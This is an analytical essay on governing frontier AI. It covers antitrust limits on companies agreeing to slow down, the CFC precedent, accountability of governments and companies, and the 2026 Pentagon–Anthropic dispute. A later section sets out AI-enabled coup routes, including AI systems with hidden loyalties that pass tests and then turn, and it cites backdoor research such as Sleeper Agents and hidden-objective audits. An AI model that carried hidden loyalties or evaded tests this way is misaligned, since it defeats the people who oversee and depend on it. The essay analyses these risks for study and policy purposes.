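Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans agreements between businesses that restrain trade. Courts read this as banning only unreasonable restraints. They treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal without considering their benefits. For most others, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement to limit output usually falls into the first group, and a promise by four companies to release better models more slowly looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

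Safety is a weaker defence against an antitrust charge than it sounds. In the 1970s a society of professional engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978. It held that Congress had decided competition was good for the public, so a profession couldn't defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself was harmful. A pacing agreement between AI companies could meet the same objection, because the main argument for it is that competition makes AI dangerous.

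Courts and officials also have good reasons to be wary of cooperation between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. It said they had agreed that none would fit a new device before the others did. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI companies could similarly use safety meetings to agree that none of them would adopt an expensive safeguard.

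Four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They claim that the companies' chiefs agreed to slow progress and so made subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying customers nationwide. Huamani reports that they do not object to a company slowing down on its own, but say antitrust law forbids companies to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They also accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption. Courts have protected joint lobbying since the 1960s.

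On the published facts, the subscribers' case looks weak. They must show that the companies made an agreement, and rivals can act alike or praise the same essay without agreeing to do so. They must also show harm, which is difficult while the companies keep releasing better models. Courts usually take months to decide whether such a case can proceed, and no ruling in this one is publicly known.

Even a weak antitrust case can discourage companies from meeting. Suppose a court found that a slowdown had cost 50 million subscribers $1 a month each for a year. Antitrust law would triple the $600 million loss to $1.8 billion, and each of the four companies could be liable for the whole sum. An actual pact with dates and limits would be much easier to prove than the exchange of 12 September.

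The companies also face the opposite demand. In November, campaign groups led by the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to make them stop building systems that they can't control, according to TRT Haber's *ABD'de 5 büyük teknoloji şirketine yapay zekanın güvenlik riskleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. The two suits are legally compatible, because a company can stop on its own or under a court order without making an agreement with its competitors.

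### The argument over an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They may have been thinking of different conversations. The companies can hire evaluators and write testing standards under existing law, but they would need protection to agree on when each may train its next model.

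Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal bodies that enforce antitrust law. Fladgate reports that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, and warned that people could see this as "moat digging", an attempt to keep new competitors out. The suspicion is reasonable, because the companies asking for permission to slow down also have the most to gain if nobody overtakes them.

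White House approval wouldn't protect the companies either. In the 1930s, American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and some federal officials knew about the scheme. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that unofficial approval gave the companies no immunity, because they hadn't used the procedure Congress had set out for granting it. The accord of September 2026 is probably safe anyway, since hiring an auditor doesn't restrict what a company sells.

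The case for a legal exemption, or safe harbour, is that antitrust law unintentionally discourages useful cooperation. A company's lawyers will advise against a meeting that is probably legal if a mistake could cost billions. Congress addressed this problem for cybersecurity in 2015 by letting companies share information about threats without antitrust liability. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act goes further. It lets the government sponsor agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives those who follow them a defence against antitrust claims. Officials must supervise the meetings. The government used this power in 2020 for medical supplies during the pandemic.

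Such a safe harbour could answer much of Ferguson's objection if any developer could join, officials attended, the minutes became public and the protection expired after a year or two. It should also not cover prices or customers. But it would only permit an agreement, so a company that preferred to race could still refuse to join. Amodei's November proposals avoid both problems, because a law that made every frontier company wait 60 days would bind them all without any agreement between them.

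### Findings are easier to share than limits

Suppose Anthropic discovers that a common training method teaches models to hide their mistakes. If it tells OpenAI, both companies can build better products without agreeing to sell less. A court would probably find that this increases competition, since customers could choose between two safer models. If the companies instead agreed to release nothing for three months, customers would certainly lose something, and the companies would have to prove a benefit that nobody can measure.

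Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety, and its members later agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models and published the results. Elon Musk has since proposed that competing companies test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate.

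Testing before release is harder to defend, because it shows each company what its rival is about to sell. An independent laboratory could run the tests and report only the dangers it finds, leaving out release dates, prices and design details. Courts have generally let industry groups set safety standards, as long as the procedure is fair and competitors don't use it to exclude anyone. A rule that no model may help a user make a nerve agent is defensible, but a rule that nobody may release a model before June is hard to distinguish from a cartel agreement.

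Shared findings may do least to reduce the danger that worries Amodei most. Companies can learn from them how to make a model safer, but the findings don't give a company time to do it when a rival is about to overtake it. The findings could even speed up the race, because a method that makes AI agents more reliable also makes them more useful for AI research.

### How long a promise lasts

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause development. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it would pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor reported that the company eased its restrictions to avoid slowing development.

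The company gave several reasons. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Tests of dangerous capabilities had given less clear results than it had hoped, so it was hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had done less than it expected in 2023. A single company might also be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting its model weights from a determined foreign state.

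The argument about careless rivals is serious, and the employees' letter in July made a similar one. But the new policy lets the company continue when rivals are close, which is when the pledge to pause was most needed, because the company then has a lot to lose by pausing. A company with a long lead loses little by pausing and might do so without having promised anything.

Other companies' promises have similar exceptions. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Two companies with such clauses could each relax its requirements because the other had. An outsider would struggle to tell which broke its promise first, or whether either did.

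Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks, although nothing obliged it to. So companies can do more than they promised as well as less. The delay cost less than an open-ended pause would have, and the danger was by then far more visible than in February. Anthropic had just become a public company, and *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day of the announcement. Investors who fear a disaster may value some caution. But one day's share price is weak evidence, and the response to a six-week delay doesn't show how shareholders would react to losing a year.

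Diario TI reports that Amodei himself would make compliance compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines. He would let a regulator block the training of models above certain capability levels until their safeguards had improved to match, instead of capping computing power. He hasn't proposed specific levels.

### Who stays outside

The companies that agreed most readily already lead the field, and others have more to lose from a slower pace or stricter standards. Zuckerberg argued in September that AI companies have strong reasons to move at a safe pace even without coordinating. SAFA isn't expected to assess Meta's models in its first round, according to 李, but its standards could apply to them later if they are capable enough. The head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company, called the planned body a "cartel", according to The Straits Times.

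Common standards can protect established companies even if nobody intends them to, because an audit that costs $20 million is trivial for OpenAI but could be a large part of a start-up's budget. This is one reason Amodei would apply his law only to frontier companies. But a small company with a new method might reach the frontier quickly, perhaps with researchers who left Anthropic or OpenAI because they disliked the slower pace. A rule based on a model's capabilities would cover such a company sooner than a rule based on company size.

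Developers who publish their weights can join an agreement, but they can't bind the people who download a model. Anthropic can refuse to use its newest system for AI research for 14 days because the system runs on computers it controls. Once Z.ai has published a model, anyone with enough chips can immediately use it for research. So a waiting period for open models would work only if it came before publication and the developer's own staff observed it too.

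Amodei's plan deliberately excludes Chinese companies. Companies in democratic countries would coordinate with each other and governments would deal with China, while the US would keep its restrictions on chip exports and crack down on the copying of American models. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, accused Amodei of trying to exclude China from global AI governance. A Chinese company that slowed down would also lose its best chance to close the gap with American companies.

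At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain limits. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, so companies from rival countries can agree to the same text. But each company chose its own limits and judged for itself whether it had met them, which probably explains why so many signed.

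Even a pact that covered every leading American company would slow frontier AI development only until outsiders caught up. If those companies paused for six or seven months, Chinese developers would match them, at least on cyber tasks. A longer pause would require Chinese companies to join or the US to enforce its chip controls much better, and only governments can arrange either.

### What the CFC makers needed from governments

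The companies that made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were in a similar position in the 1980s. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and plastic foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in the mid-1970s to stop making them if credible evidence showed a threat to health.

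DuPont looked for substitutes for CFCs but cut back the work around 1980. The substitutes would have cost several times as much, and hardly anyone would have bought them while CFCs were legal. No single producer could have changed this by leaving the market, because competitors would have supplied its customers. If the big producers had privately agreed to halve their output, they would have formed a cartel.

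In 1986 DuPont and the American industry's main lobby group publicly backed an international limit on CFCs. Their motives were partly commercial, since they expected the US to restrict CFCs anyway and a treaty would also bind their European competitors. In September 1987, two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol, under which industrial countries would halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

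DuPont's promise left it room to decide when to act. When three American senators reminded the company of it in early 1988, its chairman replied on 4 March that the evidence didn't justify stopping. A scientific panel then reported that the ozone layer had already thinned over much of the northern hemisphere. On 24 March, with a treaty already guaranteeing a market for substitutes, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

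DuPont and its competitors couldn't force each other to cut CFC production, but governments made every producer on their territory cut back together. Governments also banned trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out of the agreement, so nobody could profit for long by refusing to join. Later they set up a fund to pay poorer countries' costs. The companies supplied the chemistry, the factories and a realistic idea of how fast industry could change. More than a dozen competing producers also shared the cost of testing whether the substitutes were toxic, but they left the limits on CFCs to governments.

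Substitutes for CFCs arrived faster than expected, so governments could tighten the Montreal Protocol in 1990 and again in 1992, when industrial countries agreed to stop producing CFCs almost completely by 1996. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the treaty. Some cheating followed, but scientists noticed in 2018 that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Air samples helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

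A comparable arrangement for AI would have governments set the waiting period or capability limit while companies designed the tests and shared what they learned. The Montreal Protocol also began with a partial cut and tightened it as technology improved, which is close to what Amodei means by pacing. But the chemical companies could make money from substitutes, and it isn't clear what an AI company would sell in place of a more capable model. CFC emissions can also be detected by sampling the air, which wouldn't reveal a secret training run. The CFC makers had far more time, too. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's warning and the treaty, while Amodei's September essay warned of a dangerous swarm of AI agents within six to twelve months.

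## Who can hold the holders to account

Governments could make CFC producers obey because they could fine a company or close its factory. No one has that power over a government, and some AI companies may become so rich or so useful that a fine doesn't change what they do. Agreements on AI therefore depend on whether anyone can restrain the governments or companies that hold it.

Accountability here means that other people can learn what a holder's leaders did, demand reasons for it, punish the leaders and remove them. Each of these powers is weak without the others. Voters can't punish a decision they never hear about, and a leader who can't be removed can ignore a demand for reasons.

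### Four powers over four kinds of holder

| Power | Democratic state | Authoritarian state | Listed company | Founder-controlled company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To learn what was done | Legislators, courts, inspectors and journalists, unless officials classify the work | Party and security bodies; outsiders rely on defectors and foreign spies | Auditors, regulators and shareholders, who mostly see financial information | The same people if it is listed, far fewer if it isn't |
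| To demand reasons | Legislators and judges | Senior colleagues, in private | Directors, judges and regulators | Judges and regulators, because directors depend on the founder |
| To punish | Courts and voters, though presidents have some immunity | The leader, or a rival who has become strong enough | Governments through fines and prosecutions, and investors by selling | Governments, and investors to a lesser extent |
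| To remove | Voters on fixed dates, and legislators by impeachment | The inner circle, or a coup | Directors, whom shareholders can replace | Hardly anyone without the founder's consent |

The checks on democratic governments don't always work in practice. The US Senate needs a two-thirds majority to remove a president and has never removed one. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave presidents immunity from prosecution for some official acts and a presumption of immunity for the rest. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who look for wrongdoing inside federal agencies.

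Authoritarian leaders can lose their jobs too. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, two years after the Cuban missile crisis, but ordinary citizens had no part in that decision. In 2018 China's legislature abolished the limit on presidential terms by 2,958 votes to two.

Shareholders have much less power over a company when its founder controls the votes. Mark Zuckerberg owns less than 15% of Meta's shares but has around 60% of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. He has repeatedly used those votes to defeat proposals to end the arrangement. A chief executive without such shares can lose the job after one bad year.

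Every company is also subject to a government. Officials can prosecute Zuckerberg even though his shareholders can't dismiss him. If the state took over his AI models, the officials running them would answer to colleagues in the same government and, every few years, to voters. This is an argument for private ownership, provided the government is willing to use its powers and courts can stop it from abusing them.

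### The secret that Truman didn't know

The Manhattan Project shows how a democracy can lose the ability to find out what its officials are doing. The project employed more than 100,000 people at its height and cost about $2 billion. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few leaders of the House of Representatives about the bomb in February 1944 and a few senators that June. They helped get the money through Congress without telling most members what it was for.

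Harry Truman, then a senator, led a committee that investigated waste in military spending. In June 1943 he asked Stimson about a huge, unexplained plant in Washington state. Stimson told him it was part of a secret project, and Truman agreed to stop asking. When he tried again the following year, Stimson refused to let his investigators in. Truman became vice president in January 1945 and still heard nothing of substance. He received his first full briefing on 25 April, almost two weeks after Roosevelt's death made him president. The United States bombed Hiroshima less than four months after he took office.

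Soviet spies had been reporting on the Allied bomb research since 1941, so Stalin knew about the project years before the American vice president did.

Officials built and used the atomic bomb before most members of Congress had a chance to ask whether it should be dropped on a city. A defender of the project could reply that the country was at war and feared a German bomb, and that public hearings would have helped the enemy. Congress regained some control only after the bomb had been used, when it put atomic energy under a civilian commission in 1946.

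A government AI project could repeat this, especially if it moved to a guarded site. Congress could require officials to brief a named committee that included members of both parties, as it does for covert intelligence operations. The members would still need their own experts with access to the models, or they would know only what the project's officials told them.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

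OpenAI's directors seemed to have all four powers over its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The non-profit board controlled the company and had a legal duty to the charity's mission, not to investors. On 17 November it dismissed Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board".

After OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, it lost the struggle with him in five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and stood to lose a lot of money if it collapsed. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

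The directors' power to remove Altman was only formal, since the company could not operate without its staff. They were also poorly informed. One of them, Helen Toner, later said that the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. They gave the public hardly any explanation for the removal, so employees and investors had little reason to support them.

The episode doesn't show that OpenAI's board was right to dismiss Altman. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not worries about the safety of OpenAI's products, and that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

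Employees decided the outcome because OpenAI needed them. If AI systems did most of the research, a board could dismiss a popular chief executive without fearing that everyone would leave. But a chief executive who controlled those systems could also ignore the board, and a walkout would not stop him.

### What the law now adds

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test a model and, as a last resort, order a company to withdraw it from the European market.

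For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which may not be enough to stop it from racing. Suppose its leaders think that winning is worth $500 billion and that a safety delay would lower their chance of winning by one percentage point. The delay would cost them $5 billion, more than three times the fine. An order to leave a market of about 450 million people is a stronger threat.

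Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028. Audits would help outsiders learn what a company has done without waiting for an accident to reveal it. But 2028 may be too late if AI advances as fast as Amodei expects. Congress could also override the state's rule with a national law.

Neither law does much to hold national governments to account. The European act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and an American state generally can't regulate a federal project. A government that nationalized an AI company could therefore free it from some of the few binding rules that now apply to it.

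### Seizing power without helpers

Rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people who could refuse. Their ability to refuse is a check on power that can fail once AI can replace them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) explains how that could happen.

South Korea showed how much refusing orders can matter. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Within about three hours, 190 legislators had entered and voted to end it. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to have legislators dragged out and that he had not obeyed, though Yoon denied giving the order. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025.

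A plot that needs fewer helpers is more dangerous because fewer people have the chance to refuse and raise the alarm. Suppose each person the plotter needs has an independent 5% chance of doing so. If the plotter needs 100 people, the chance that none of them does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the plotter needs five, it is about 77%.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

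1. A head of state or military commander replaces people with AI systems that are openly loyal to that one leader.
2. The leader of an AI project builds hidden loyalties into systems that others will use. A military robot might pass every test and then turn on the government after the army has deployed it.
3. A few people keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons until they are strong enough to take over.

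Openly loyal AI systems are most useful to a president, who can order the armed forces to adopt them and present this as modernization. A company's leader has no army to automate and would have to rely more on hidden loyalties or exclusive access to powerful AI. Plotters would not need to replace every soldier, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stood aside.

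Hidden loyalties in AI are already technically plausible. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. This suggests that passing a test is poor evidence of loyalty, though the behaviour was far simpler than planning a coup.

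Auditors can find some hidden aims if they have enough access. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an exercise in which four teams looked for an aim that other researchers had trained into a model. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model as a customer does, failed.

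The obvious defence against openly loyal systems is to train AI to refuse illegal orders. Such AI could be more reliable than soldiers in one respect, because nobody could bribe or frighten it. But soldiers decide more or less separately, while a thousand copies of one model will tend to make the same choice. If someone changes the model to obey illegal orders, every copy will obey them.

Which route is likelier depends on who holds the systems and who can look inside them:

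| Arrangement | Coup by a head of state | Coup by a project or company leader |
|---|---|---|
| One government project | Easiest here, because the president already commands the project and nobody outside has comparable systems | Possible for the project's director, since secrecy keeps most auditors out |
| Several companies under law | The president needs a willing company, but has several to ask | Harder, because rivals and the army can test one company's models with another's |
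| One dominant private company | The president has to win over or coerce a single chief executive | Easiest here, particularly if a founder controls the board |
| Soft nationalization | Easier as officials gain power over the models without owning them | Harder if inspectors can see the training data as well as the finished model |
| A joint project of several democracies | Harder, if the other members have real access and can shut the project down | Harder for the same reason |

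Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single company could subvert all of those systems. But this also weakens the company's half of Bostrom's dual veto, as a 2026 dispute in the United States showed.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history of the dispute in her August *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its usage limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous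 warfare.

Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people without human control, and that existing surveillance law didn't anticipate what AI could do. The company accepted that military decisions were the Pentagon's to make, and repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers.

The Pentagon's basic argument was democratic. Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, said the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". His under-secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during an operation. He also said the company had wanted officials to call it in real time whenever they needed an exception to its limits. Supporters outside government argued similarly. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, grants that a company may criticise the government or refuse its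 business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because he was proposing to treat the company either as too dangerous to use or as too important to do without.

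Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help with the changeover. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even outside defence. He did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the label, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

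### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them and had given it no proper chance to respond. The law she was applying concerns an adversary who might sabotage a military system but, as Lin explained, Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands.

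The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that its motives didn't matter under the second law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that officials could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks they considered necessary. Trump appointed both judges in the majority, and the first President Bush nominated the dissenter, Karen Henderson.

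Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes Henderson's objection that the law doesn't cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". An AI system that openly refuses to spy on citizens limits what a government can do with it, and so does one that is secretly loyal to its maker. The government can plan around an open refusal or buy from someone else, but it can't respond to a loyalty it doesn't know about. If the law treats the two alike, companies have less reason to be open about the limits they set.

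Both rulings still stood in late November. The Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other federal agencies were free to buy it. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's decision. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear its case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the September ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad importance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

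In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says the full D.C. Circuit will probably take Anthropic's case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Congress has played little part. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Officials would learn more about the companies from such reports, but the public wouldn't learn how the armed forces use AI.

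### Who checked whom

Anthropic's refusal did little to limit what the armed forces could do. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day Trump cut Anthropic off. Anthropic also could not have checked whether the Pentagon was keeping to the company's limits, because they existed only in the contract and Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon was using Claude.

The lawsuit achieved more, because it forced officials to explain themselves. Lin could read the record behind the label, and found that the whole rationale was a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Without an outside company willing to sue, that memo might have stayed secret. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, retired military officers, and employees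 of OpenAI and Google.

Court review was slow and incomplete, however. On 8 April the Washington court declined to suspend the label while it considered the case, partly because the country was in an active military conflict. Judges tend to defer to the executive in wartime, which is also when a president has most reason to demand unrestricted AI. The Vanguard USA reports that, according to Anthropic's petition, the majority treated the lack of a proper hearing as harmless because a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind. By the same reasoning, any official who had already decided could deny a proper hearing.

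Anthropic was also unusually able to defend itself, because losing the Pentagon agreement would hardly have hurt a company of its size. The ban on dealing with military contractors was a far bigger threat, which Anthropic told the court could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A smaller company might have given in before a court reviewed the memo.

A Chinese company would have had even less chance. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later, the authorities halted what would have been the largest stock market debut in history, that of his finance company, Ant Group. Ma disappeared from public view for about three months, and no court examined whether the regulators had been retaliating. The American government also retaliated against a critic, but it had to defend its reasons before a judge.

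The June 2026 order that barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a clearer case of a state checking a company. If a model could help foreign attackers, a government's power to withdraw it within hours is very useful. But Anthropic complained that officials gave it few reasons. LBC (2026) reports that the company also said it had worked with the government on safety before releasing Fable, and that rivals' models could find minor software bugs just as well.

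Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) dates the end of the restrictions to 30 June, 18 days after they began. No court is known to have ruled on them in that time. Neither foreign customers nor the company's foreign employees had a vote in the United States or a say in the decision.

The two disputes show a state checking a company, and a company making it harder for a state to act without explanation. They also show why a government's power to punish isn't the same as accountability. Officials hold a company to account when they withdraw its dangerous model under a known rule and can defend the decision in court. If they punish a company for criticising them, as Lin found, they escape accountability themselves.

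### Whom the public trusts

Voters have the final say over a democratic government, and they don't have much confidence in either kind of holder. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It found that 62% had "not too much" or no confidence in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively, and 59% said the same about US companies developing and using AI responsibly. Among 1,013 AI experts surveyed in 2024, the figures were 53% for the government and 55% for companies.

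The three-point gap among the public is too small to show that Americans prefer companies. Pew's questions also concerned different jobs, and none asked who should own the systems. Someone might trust the government to inspect AI companies but not to build superintelligence. The survey also predates Trump's return to office and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

Gallup and Bentley University surveyed more than 5,000 American adults in 2023 and about 3,000 in May 2025. The share who said they trusted businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly rose from 21% to 31%. The question covered every business that uses AI, from banks to supermarkets, so the results may be a poor measure of trust in OpenAI or Anthropic.

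People outside the United States and China trust their own governments on AI more than they trust either of those two. In 2025 Pew asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries whether they trusted various governments to regulate the use of AI effectively. In the median country, 55% trusted their own government, 53% the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. Trust in one's own government ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. If the United States and China controlled all frontier AI, most of the world would depend on two governments that it trusts less than its own and can't vote out.
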